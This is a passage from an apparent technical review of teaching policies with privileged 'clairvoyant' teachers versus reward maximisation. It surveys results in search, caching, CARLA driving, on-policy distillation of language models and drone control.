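SAIL had the lowest cost on every type of map but one. On the forest maps, it settled on a good policy by the sixth round and cross-entropy search by the twelfth, while Q-learning never did. The Q-learning result is doubtful, though, because Q-learning did not beat the straight-line rule (last column) on any type of map. That rule always expands the point closest to the goal in a straight line, and this distance was one of the 17 numbers that Q-learning's network received. A learner that cannot match a rule based on one of its own inputs has not trained properly, so its failure is weak evidence about what reward maximisation could do with more rounds or better settings. Cross-entropy search was more competitive, nearly tying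 with SAIL on alternating gaps and clearly winning on the single trap.

*Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows more clearly why Q-learning struggles with such problems. A planner looks for the shortest route through a network of possible movements, and the slow part is checking movements for collisions. The policy decides which movement to check next. Each movement is unchecked, free or blocked, so six movements give 3⁶ = 729 situations and eight give 6,561. Plain Q-learning solved the smaller problem after about 1,000 episodes and the larger one after about 3,000. The networks in the paper's main tests had roughly 1,600 to 33,000 movements, too many to list every situation in a table.

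For those networks, the policies used only a few features, such as the chance that a movement is blocked and the detour that would result. The imitating student, trained with DAgger on the choices of a teacher that was given every blocked movement, improved faster than Q-learning on the same kind of policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to very different situations sharing the same features, which makes Q-learning's estimates oscillate. A larger neural network might have reduced the problem, but they did not try one.

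Imitation also performed poorly on the hardest problems, in which a robot arm reaches into clutter. In one set of these problems, the median number of movements checked was 95.5 for the cloned student, 50 for the DAgger student, and 38 for a rule that simply works backwards from the goal.

### Workloads whose future is on record

On a computer, a teacher can sometimes be literally clairvoyant, because it has access to future requests. A *cache* is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. When it is full and the processor requests something new, one of the stored items must be removed, or evicted. In 1966 László Belady described the best possible rule, which is to evict the item whose next use is furthest ahead. Suppose the cache holds A and B, the processor requests C, and the following requests will be A, C, A and B. Evicting B leads to only one further miss (a request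 for an item that isn't in the cache), on the last request, while evicting A leads to a miss on the next request and at least one more later, whichever item is evicted next.

Belady's rule requires knowing future requests, so a running computer cannot apply it, but it is easy to compute on a recording of past requests. In *An Imitation Learning Approach for Cache Replacement*, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the rule to teach a neural network that sees only the requests so far. They trained the network on-policy, and it achieved more cache hits than earlier replacement rules on recorded programs and on a web search workload. They compared it mainly with other replacement rules, both hand-designed and learned, so the results show that imitation works here but not that reinforcement learning would have done worse.

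Sinclair and colleagues (2022) compared hindsight learning with reinforcement learning in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*. Their largest problem was packing cloud customers' virtual machines, which vary in size, onto physical machines. A good packing depends on which requests come next and how long each customer stays. Given a recording from a large provider, a planner can calculate the value of each choice in hindsight, and the policy learns from these values. In simulations on such recordings, the policy outperformed both the usual packing rules and established reinforcement learning methods.

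These tasks suit a clairvoyant teacher unusually well. The requests do not depend on what the policy does, so one recording is enough to work out the consequences of every possible decision. No other agent has to train the teacher. The policy also cannot learn about the future by acting, so it loses nothing by imitating a teacher that never seeks information.

Hindsight can still mislead the student. For example, an employer with one post meets three candidates in turn and must accept or reject each on the spot. The first is worth 5, the second is worth 4, and the third is worth 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. After rejecting the first, a teacher that knows the third candidate's worth takes the better of the other two, for an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. That is more than 5, so the student learns to reject the first candidate. But the student doesn't know the third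 candidate's worth, so its best remaining choice is the second, and it gets 4 instead of 5. The same over-optimism kept the student waiting at the doors in the tiger problem. Sinclair and colleagues call this error *hindsight bias*, and their guarantee depends on it being small.

### Simulated driving

Driving is the hardest of these tests, and most of the work has used CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, traffic and weather. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CARLA's best-known clairvoyant teacher. This teacher is a network that receives an overhead map marked with every car, lane and traffic light, and learns by imitation to predict where CARLA's built-in autopilot will drive. It then teaches a second network that receives only the camera image. Because the teacher can label any situation immediately, the student can train on-policy.

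The student from *Learning by Cheating* solved nearly all of the driving tests that existed at the time, but scored 8.9 out of 100 on the Leaderboard, a harder test that the CARLA team published later. The Leaderboard has long routes and staged emergencies, such as a pedestrian running into the road. Its score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. For example, a car that covers 80% of a route, hits one pedestrian (a factor of 0.5) and runs one stop sign (0.8) scores 80 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32.

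Huang (2021), in *End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation*, ran the autopilot, the teacher and the student ten times each on 26 routes and compared their driving offences. The student's most common offence was running red lights, which made up a much smaller share of the autopilot's and teacher's offences. The teacher's map clearly shows the state of the light, while in the student's camera image a light is only a few pixels across. The student seems to have relied on other cars instead. That works behind another car in the same lane, but at the front of the queue the student often followed the cross-traffic into the junction against its own red light.

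The student completed only about 40% as much of its routes as the teacher did but hit vehicles the same number of times, so it crashed into them roughly two and a half times as often for the distance it covered. It also strayed from its lane 172 times in 260 runs, compared with 59 for the teacher. On one street, it braked behind the car in front in seven runs out of ten. In the other three, it drove into the car and kept accelerating. Huang suspects that neither the autopilot nor the teacher had such collisions often enough for the student to learn what to do next.

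Some of the failures come from the teachers and the test. None of the three teachers was built to handle stop signs, and the autopilot had the most vehicle collisions of all. The simulator's traffic lights change from yellow to red so fast that even a careful driver can end up in the junction on red.

Huang then tried to improve the teacher by adding reward to its training. He recorded about 19 hours of the teacher's driving, rewarded progress and penalised offences, and trained a new network on a mixture of imitation and Q-learning. None of the four versions he tested beat the teacher. The network learned only from recordings, without practising in the simulator, so it could assign a high value to a manoeuvre that had never been tried. This is a known weakness of *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recordings. The result is therefore weak evidence about what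 practice in the simulator would have achieved.

By that time the Leaderboard's top method was another offline one, World on Rails, from the same research group as *Learning by Cheating*. It also has a clairvoyant teacher, so its lead is not clear evidence that reward beats imitation. The method takes recorded drives and assumes that all other road users would have moved exactly as they did, whatever the car had done. Using the true positions of everything, it calculates the total reward that each of 28 possible actions would lead to over the next 1.25 seconds. A network that sees only camera images then learns to prefer the actions with the highest values. This is very close to value imitation, whereas the student from *Learning by Cheating* only copied a good driver's route.

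Running red lights was still the most common error of the camera policy from World on Rails, and 43 of its 140 test runs ended because it had left the route. Huang traced some of the errors to the labels. A planning horizon of 1.25 seconds is sometimes too short to include a yellow light turning red or a fast car reaching the junction. At some red lights, the calculated values even favoured driving on.

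*CaRL* (2025) trains a driving policy in CARLA by reinforcement learning with a simple reward. The policy earns reward for completing the route, and an offence either reduces that reward by a factor or ends the episode. Earlier systems summed many separate rewards for speed, position and heading. The simple reward worked better when the researchers scaled up training, and the policy clearly outperformed other reward-trained ones. However, it drives using exact road and traffic data from the simulator, so it could serve as a teacher but does not compete with students that drive from camera images.

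*LEAD* (2025) addresses the imitation gap in CARLA, where the teacher sees cars hidden behind other cars and knows what their drivers are about to do. When the teacher brakes for a car that the student's sensors can't detect, nothing in the student's input explains the braking. The researchers made the teacher rely less on such knowledge and gave the student a fuller description of the route. The resulting student set new records on the main public CARLA tests for sensor-based driving policies. Like the noisy teachers of Song and colleagues, this teacher became more useful when its behaviour was easier to predict from what the student could see.

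*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) uses a simpler motorway simulator to examine how much hidden traffic a student can cope with. At every step, each nearby car has a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of being hidden from the policy. The student maximises reward but is also penalised for departing from a teacher that sees all the cars. Haklidir compared several strengths of this penalty with an ordinary reward maximiser. No policy learned by imitation alone, so the study tests whether guidance improves on reward alone.

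With 10% of the cars hidden, guidance barely changed the score, which was 136.6 for the unguided policy and 138.8 for the best guided one. With 25% hidden, the scores were 81.9 and 126.6, though most results at these two levels come from one training run each. With half of the cars hidden, Haklidir ran every method three times. The unguided policy averaged 75.2 and a policy with constant guidance averaged 105.6. The best result, 116.5, came from guidance that started strong and faded on a fixed schedule.

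These gaps overstate the teacher's benefit. The guided policies saw the last three observations, while the unguided one saw only the latest. Because cars vanish independently at each step, a policy with one observation misses half of them, but only one in eight is missing from all three observations. The guided policies also trained with a critic that saw every car, which can help a reward maximiser even without a teacher.

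Haklidir expected the best results from a method that increases guidance when the student is unsure. It trains five small networks to predict the next observation and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. With half of the cars hidden, this method averaged only 89.2. A hidden car appears in the data as a row of zeros, and networks trained mostly on zeros soon all predict zeros. The guidance therefore fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps, even though this was the setting where the student was missing the most information. Haklidir suggests training the five networks to predict the full state, but has not tested this.

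### Safety and changed conditions

Nearly all of these experiments report how fast a method learns and its final score. A simulated humanoid that falls over loses some reward, but nobody counts the falls. Two methods with the same final score could therefore differ greatly in how often they failed during training, which matters when some of the learning takes place on a real machine.

The CARLA tests count accidents only for the finished policy and combine them with route completion into one score. A car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, while a car that harms nobody but gets stuck 40% of the way along scores 40. Huang also found cases in which bad driving raised the score. One of his policies regularly swung too wide on a turn, entered the wrong lane behind a police car, and followed it slowly through the junction. It avoided the penalty for running the stop sign,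 which the better driver incurred every time. On other routes, a traffic jam that the policy had not caused sometimes cleared and sometimes ended the run, so the score depended partly on luck.

Tests under changed conditions are even rarer. *Learning by Cheating* fell from near-perfect results on one set of roads to 8.9 on another, so a good score on one set may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. However, no reward-trained policy with the same camera took both tests. The policy from *World on Rails* hit no vehicles on one route by day but hit several on the same route at night, so learning from reward values does not by itself protect a policy against changed conditions.

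In the most deliberate test of this kind, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a student on maps with a single wall, then replaced a growing share of the test maps with forests, which it had never seen. The student outperformed the best simple rule for forests until forests made up about 60% of the test maps. They did not test their Q-learning policy this way.

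## Experiments on language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so each token is a decision and a long answer is an episode of thousands of decisions. Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on answers that people or stronger models have written. This is behaviour cloning, and errors can compound as they do for a robot.

### A score for every token

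On-policy distillation applies DAgger's remedy to language models. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the teacher, another language model. The student therefore learns from a full distribution at each state, rather than the single action that DAgger's teacher provides.

A much-cited account, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, appeared in October 2025 and credits DAgger as an inspiration. Its loss is the *reverse KL divergence*:

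$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t}\big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big].$$

Here x is the problem, y is the student's answer, y_{<t} is the part of y before token t, and c is any information that only the teacher sees. In Thinking Machines' experiments, c is empty and the teacher is a stronger model. If c contains the solution, the teacher is clairvoyant. The student optimises each token without regard to later tokens, so this method is action imitation.

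Suppose the problem is 5 + 2 × 3, and the student writes "5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21". The student gives starting with the addition a probability of 60%, and the teacher gives it 3%, so the penalty for this token is ln(0.60/0.03) ≈ 3.0. The student later gives "21" a probability of 95%, and the teacher gives it 97%, so the penalty is ln(0.95/0.97) ≈ −0.02. The final answer is wrong, but it follows from "7 × 3", so nearly all the penalty is for the first step. Thinking Machines found the same pattern with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student was penalised for the phrases that led it to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not for the wrong final answer.

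The usual reward-maximising alternative is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, say eight, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its result is correct and 0 otherwise. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, every token in those two answers gets a score of +1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58, including the tokens of any correct steps. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore gives a 10,000-token answer a single score, whereas distillation gives a score for each token, though many of these are close to zero because the student and teacher mostly agree.

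### What each method costs

The best-known comparison of the compute used by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation comes from the 2025 technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Thinking Machines quotes its figures. Both methods started from a model that had already trained on a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

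The 1,800 hours do not include the teacher's training. The teacher was a larger Qwen3 model, itself trained partly by reinforcement learning. A company that wants many small models can train one teacher and use it for all of them, but it could not have produced the first large model by imitating a teacher.

Thinking Machines repeated the distillation with Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 problems had brought this model to 60%, and on-policy distillation on about 77,000 raised it to 70%. Thinking Machines estimated that distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than further supervised fine-tuning would have, depending on whether the teacher's written answers already exist. It did not run that further fine-tuning, but extrapolated from a trend that it would need about two million problems. It ran no reinforcement learning either, so only Qwen's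 tenfold saving comes from comparing two measured runs. Developers have still adopted the method widely. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers.

These teachers had no hidden information, so the experiments did not test clairvoyance. Zhao and colleagues tested a clairvoyant teacher, a frozen copy of the student that is given a worked solution. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 and averaged the percentage scores over three mathematics competitions.

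| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| Self-distillation, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation used far fewer tokens than GRPO. The student wrote one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 each, making its total limit about 125 times as high. Self-distillation clearly outperformed GRPO only for the smallest model. For the other two, the best checkpoints of the two methods were less than one point apart, and after 100 steps self-distillation scored below GRPO's best. Choosing checkpoints by their test scores also inflates the results of both methods.

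The choice of problems put GRPO at a particular disadvantage. Within 100 steps, more than half of its batches on the smallest model contained only groups in which every answer had the same reward, so these batches gave no learning signal. Problems that the model solves some of the time would have wasted less training.

In self-distillation, the smallest model hardly improved with reverse KL but improved much more with *forward KL*, which averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. Zhao and colleagues also had to cap how much any one token could contribute to the loss, because the teacher's and student's predictions differed more on connecting words than on mathematics.

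### Agents whose reasoning is hidden

Many companies hide the reasoning of their strongest models. A customer can see that the model looked up a user's account and then opened an order, but not why. Supervised fine-tuning on a record of these actions teaches a student model to act without the reasoning that led to them.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* offers a way round this, called π-Distill, which turns the recorded actions into hints. A hint may be the full list of commands, the commands without their details, or a summary that the student model itself has written. One copy of the model sees the hint and attempts the task, reasoning in its own words. Its objective is

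$$J_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}\big[R\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}\big),$$

so it maximises reward but pays for straying from what the student would do without the hint. The student trains on the teacher's attempts, weighted by their reward. Teacher and student share one set of weights, so either can benefit from what the other learns.

The researchers took their records from a DeepSeek model whose reasoning is visible, so they could compare π-Distill with the standard recipe of supervised fine-tuning on the full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. π-Distill did better on a travel-planning test and on customer service for a simulated shop, although it used only the actions. An on-policy version also beat the standard recipe in some cases. Because both versions also train on reward, the result shows that hints help a reward maximiser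 find successful attempts, but not that imitation could replace the reward.

### How much the hidden solution contributes

Zhang, Chow and colleagues had already found that a teacher can help a student when given the answer to the wrong problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*. They showed the teacher a worked solution to a different problem, with a note that it was not a hint. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B rose from 28.5% to 45.0% when the teacher's prompt contained the right solution, and to 55.8% when it contained the unrelated one. The unrelated solution gave the better average in eight of nine comparisons.

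The starting score of 28.5% is for the model answering directly. Zhao and colleagues measured 75.8% for the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on, before any distillation. Much of the improvement may therefore come from longer reasoning that the model could already do. The teacher's prompt can also lower the student's accuracy. With Qwen3-4B, the student's score fell from 23% to about 1% when the teacher was given no solution of any kind. When the teacher's examples came from physics instead of mathematics, accuracy fell and many of the generated answers repeated themselves endlessly.

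He, Li and Chen (2026), in *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation*, examined how hints change a teacher's token probabilities. They kept the student's answers fixed and showed the teacher either the correct final answer or an incorrect one. When both hints noticeably changed a token's probability, they changed it in the same direction 88.7% of the time. A correct worked solution changed the probability of "maybe" in 97% of its occurrences, but changed the probability of most digits in fewer than one in ten. They therefore measure how far such prompts alone shift the teacher and train the student only on disagreement beyond that range. This discards more than a third of the signal, but the students still did better than with ordinary distillation.

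The hint can also be much shorter. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions, averaging 657 tokens, with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that named a method, framed the problem or gave only its category. The full solution was best for the 1.7B student, but framing the problem beat it by 1.4 points for the 4B student, and naming a method beat it by 1.6 points for the 8B student. Each of these leads amounts to little more than one of the 90 competition problems, though the framing and category hints still led on average across three training runs at both sizes. For the two larger students, the final answer alone scored within 0.2 points of the full solution.

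All of these studies use competition mathematics, where the student probably knows most of the techniques already. *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems for which the student lacks some of the knowledge it needs. In these problems a familiar formula stops being valid, but language models often apply it anyway. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide grows almost in proportion to small increases in concentration, but more slowly for large ones. For a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre and the correct one gives 3.71.

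Qwen3-8B never solved seven such problems unaided, but could solve them when the prompt stated the right formula. Ran and colleagues then used a copy of the model with the formula in its prompt as the teacher. The student never saw the formula, yet it went from 0% to 71% correct. It stayed at 0% when the teacher had no formula or a formula from another problem. A clairvoyant teacher can therefore pass on hidden knowledge just by scoring the student's own attempts.

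Reinforcement learning did badly on cases like these. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed 14 of the cases in all 1,280 attempts, and 13 of them remained unsolved after training on reward alone. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight contains a success only about 8% of the time. If it never succeeds, GRPO gets no learning signal, as with the lock and its ten-press code. The student's early success rate predicted well which cases reinforcement learning would solve. For distillation, the teacher's performance once it had the formula was the better predictor.

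Ran and colleagues also combined the two methods. They chose cases that reinforcement learning had failed to teach and randomly assigned each one zero to four worked examples for the model to copy. After another round of reinforcement learning, cases with examples ended up 61 points ahead of those without. Most of that improvement came during reinforcement learning, after copying the examples had made occasional success possible.

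### Students that stop checking

A teacher that sees the solution does not need to write "wait, let me check that". In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) show that learning from such a teacher can harm models that reason at length before answering. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as its teacher, the student's average score over three competitions rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher also saw the solution, the student's average fell instead to 35.0%. It fell to 30.8% when the teacher was a copy of the student that saw the solution. They self-distilled five reasoning models in this way, and all five got worse.

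The larger teacher then scored the same student answers with and without the solution. In an answer that went on to reach the correct result, the teacher with the solution assigned one "but" a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. After training with that teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. With the uninformed teacher, the rate hardly changed. This is an example of the imitation gap, since the student copied the confidence of a teacher that had the solution.

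How much self-distillation hurts performance depends on the token limit. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models did as well as the original models or better, because they reached their answers in fewer tokens. They generally fell behind at limits of 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models gain most from reconsidering their work.

Zhao and colleagues probably avoided this problem because their student answered directly during training. When Kaur and colleagues turned off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode during training and turned it back on for the test, the model kept its average of 59%. When the mode was on throughout, the average dropped to 53%. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports that a similar method lowered the same model's results by 8 to 11 points. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it a full solution.

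Kaur and colleagues do not claim that the missing second thoughts cause the lower scores. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They trained a 7B model with GRPO but penalised ten words of doubt, such as "hmm", "maybe" and "check", even in correct answers. Its answers became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the harm. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Two models trained on their own correct answers with the doubt left out fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3% on AIME 2024, or by two and four problems out of 30.

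A student's confidence does no harm if the test resembles the training. On chemistry questions of only six types, self-distillation learned faster than GRPO and produced shorter answers. Kim and colleagues then varied the number of mathematics problems in training. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the problems it trained on, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On competition problems outside the training set, its students scored lower than the model had before this training. This drop on unfamiliar problems is evidence against the claim that a clairvoyant teacher produces robust students.

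In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some self-distilled students justify steps by citing a reference solution that is not in their prompt. To correct this, they adjusted the teacher's internal activations during scoring so that the teacher mentioned the reference less and reconsidered more. The resulting students mentioned a reference and reconsidered as often as the original model did, and they were more accurate than students trained with ordinary self-distillation.

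### Why a better performer may teach worse

With the solution in view, the teacher of Kaur and colleagues solved more problems than the student and did so in fewer tokens. The student learned the brevity but not the accuracy. Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, worked out what a teacher would have to do instead. They asked when a distillation update moves the student in the direction that raises the student's own expected reward. One teacher that guarantees this is

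$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s,c)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

Here π is the student, A(s, a) is how much better than average the *student* would do after action a, β is a constant, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a student can either guess the root of an equation and check it, or work through the algebra. It succeeds 10% of the time when it guesses and 60% when it uses algebra, and it tries each half the time, so its average success rate is 35%. A teacher that can see the root guesses it every time, and its scores push the student towards guessing. The ideal teacher scores each step by what the student could do next, as the privileged critic did for robots, so A is −0.25 for guessing and +0.25 for algebra. With β = 0.25, the ideal teacher gives guessing a probability of 12% and algebra 88%.

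In practice nobody knows A, so their method, JOLT, approximates this teacher. It rewards the informed copy for solving the task and penalises it for departing from the student. The student then learns on-policy from the informed copy. This resembles π-Distill, except that the student generates the answers it trains on. In a variant, JOLT+, the student also receives reward. The figures are percentages.

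| Training | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Using apps (AppWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.4 | 46.1 | 62.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 45.3 | 29.5 |
| π-Distill | 42.3 | 38.2 | 59.9 |
| JOLT | 72.1 | 47.6 | 51.9 |
| JOLT+ | 72.6 | 49.1 | 72.1 |

On the mathematics problems, JOLT matched GRPO's accuracy while generating a thirteenth as many tokens. Ardywibowo and colleagues measured the errors in each method's updates. GRPO's updates were noisy but in the right direction on average, while those of ordinary self-distillation had little noise but a consistent error that grew during training. More data averages out noise but doesn't reduce a consistent error, which would explain why self-distillation improves quickly at first and then levels off.

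On longer tasks, imitating the teacher alone did worse than GRPO. On AppWorld, where the model operates simulated phone and web applications, JOLT was ten points behind GRPO, and only the version that also rewarded the student beat it. The methods ranked in the same order on a test of command-line work, although each method had only one training run on that test.

The hidden information can also come from the model's own correct answers. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) adds distillation to ordinary GRPO. Whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, the teacher sees the shortest right one while it scores the opening of the longest wrong one. The method needs no supplied solutions and beat plain GRPO in all nine comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B. For the smaller models, a teacher given a written solution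 was still better overall.

### Reward or the student's own answers

Two papers from 2025 argue that reinforcement learning has advantages over supervised copying. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al.) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24, with the jack, queen and king all counting as 10. When the face cards were changed to count as 11, 12 and 13, training on reward improved performance under the new rule, while supervised copying reduced it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's older skills better than supervised fine-tuning when both reach the same level on the new task.

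In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues asked why reinforcement learning helps when, in theory, it adds no information to the training data. They argued that judging text is often easier to learn than writing it, and that a learned reward model narrows the search for a good policy. The advantage disappeared when they reduced the task to writing two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge.

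Reinforcement learning differs from supervised copying in two ways. The reward maximiser gets a different signal, and it trains on its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the preserved skills to the second difference, because a model that learns from its own outputs stays closer to where it started. Thinking Machines got a supporting result without using any reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on company documents and mixed in ordinary conversations so that it would not forget how to chat. Conversations written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved this skill better than those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

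On reasoning tasks, experiments by Kim and colleagues on a 7B model and by Kaur and colleagues on a 1.7B model further distinguish the two explanations. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024.

| Model | Signal | Text the student trains on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | copying | its own correct answers, written unaided | 54.8 | 51.0 |
| 7B | copying | its own correct answers, written with the solution in view | 54.8 | 20.2 |
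| 7B | reward (GRPO) | its current answers | 54.7 | 56.0 |
| 7B | self-teacher with the solution | its current answers | 54.7 | about 33 |
| 1.7B | larger teacher without the solution | its current answers | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| 1.7B | larger teacher with the solution | its current answers | 50.2 | 46.7 |

Scores fell when the teacher could see the solution, even when the student trained on its own current answers. More generally, they fell clearly or sharply wherever the text or the teacher's scores relied on information the student would not have. Reward was not necessary for improvement, since the 1.7B student improved without any. Copying itself did little damage in the first row, where the drop of 3.8 points is about one problem. However, that row still involved some reward, because someone had to check which answers were correct.

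It is less clear whether reward helps a model generalise beyond what its own answers provide. Ran and colleagues tested their models on 46 new problems in which the standard method fails. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B from 2% to 17%, while the models that learned from a teacher with the formula stayed below 10%. But the two kinds of training used different settings, and Ran and colleagues do not compare them directly.

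The Qwen3 report comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two methods. Both start from a similar model and train on the student's own answers, so the main difference is whether the score comes from a reward or from a stronger teacher with no hidden information. The student trained with the teacher scored seven points higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 63.3% versus 61.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

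## Robots and vehicles trained with clairvoyant teachers

A mistake during training can make a drone hit a tree, whereas a bad answer from a language model wastes some computing time. So when some of the learning happens on a real machine, it matters who controls the machine before the student is competent. DAgger gradually hands control to the student to collect examples of its mistakes, which gives the student many chances to crash.

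### Letting the planner fly

Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, describe a way to collect similar examples without letting the student fly at all. Their teacher is a planner that has the exact position and speed of the drone and the location of every obstacle. It uses a rough physical model to plan a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again, a method called *model-predictive control*. The student gets the drone's speed and orientation, plus either 30 laser distance readings or a tiny camera image. At each step the planner looks for the controller π that minimises

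$$J_t(\pi\mid x_t)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(u\mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(u\mid o_t)\big),$$

where x_t is the true state, o_t is what the student observes, u is the action and π_θ is the student. J_t is the expected cost of the flight ahead, including a penalty for coming close to obstacles. The second term penalises the planner for departing from what the student would do, so the planner ends up in many of the situations that the student would have reached. The labels come from a separate plan without this second term.

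Suppose the best turn is 20 degrees and the student would turn 10. The first term grows with the square of the planner's distance from the best turn, and the second with the square of its distance from the student's turn. In open air, where the two terms have equal weight, the planner turns 15 degrees. Near a tree, a wrong turn is more dangerous, and if the first term has nine times the weight of the second, the planner turns 19 degrees. The label is 20 degrees in both cases.

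Kahn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone in a winding canyon and a forest, with ten training runs per method and two minutes of flight per round. PLATO averaged less than one crash per round, about the same as a planner that ignored the student. DAgger crashed often once the planner's share of control fell, and so did coaching, a variant that gives the student easier labels. A carefully chosen handover reduced the number of crashes, but it helped little when the researchers moved the drone from the canyon to the forest halfway through training, because the student then had control in an environment it had not trained in. PLATO still averaged less than one crash per round. Its final policies were at least as good as those of the best DAgger versions, and it reached them sooner.

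Kahn and colleagues also prove that the student's extra cost grows only linearly with the horizon T, as it does for DAgger, if the teacher can recover quickly from the student's mistakes. The proof requires the planner to stay very close to the student in every state, with a divergence that shrinks as 1/T². This requirement is hard to reconcile with the crash counts, because the planner avoids crashes by departing from the student when necessary. In practice, the researchers raised λ from zero until the planner began to fly worse.

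An earlier experiment by the same group helps to explain where the safety comes from. Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, compared teachers that replanned during the flight with one that followed a controller computed in advance. All the teachers had the full state, and their students learned by imitation. When the physical model was accurate, the fixed controller crashed only once in the two training tasks, which were flying round a pillar and down a hallway. The researchers then made two of the rotors spin at speeds 8% off what the model assumed. The fixed controller now crashed 46 times at the pillar (roughly 13% of training flights) and 76 times in the hallway (roughly 63%), while the replanning teachers never crashed. To keep training safe when the model was inaccurate, the clairvoyant teacher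 therefore had to keep correcting for the drone's actual position.

Safe training did not guarantee a good student either. With the faulty rotors, the student trained with the full replanning method averaged 96 seconds of flight in a test forest, compared with 60 for the fixed controller's student. In a winding hallway, the two students flew for only 28.5 and 26 seconds, although one teacher had crashed 76 times in training and the other had never crashed.

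Both studies used simulated drones, and neither tested a policy that learned from reward by trial and error. Such a policy would probably crash at least as often as DAgger's student, because it has to try its own actions. On a real drone, the planner would also need to know the drone's exact position during training, for example from motion-capture cameras. With PLATO, the student first flies on its own after training, and it could still crash then.

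### Four minutes on a dirt track

Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, trained a student on a real vehicle, a 22-kilogram rally car one-fifth the size of a normal car. The teacher was a planner that used satellite positioning and motion sensors costing more than $6,000. The student used one camera and wheel-speed sensors costing less than $500. The car had to drive for a minute round an oval dirt track, about 3 metres wide, at a target speed of 7.5 metres per second. At 50 decisions per second, the horizon was 3,000 decisions.

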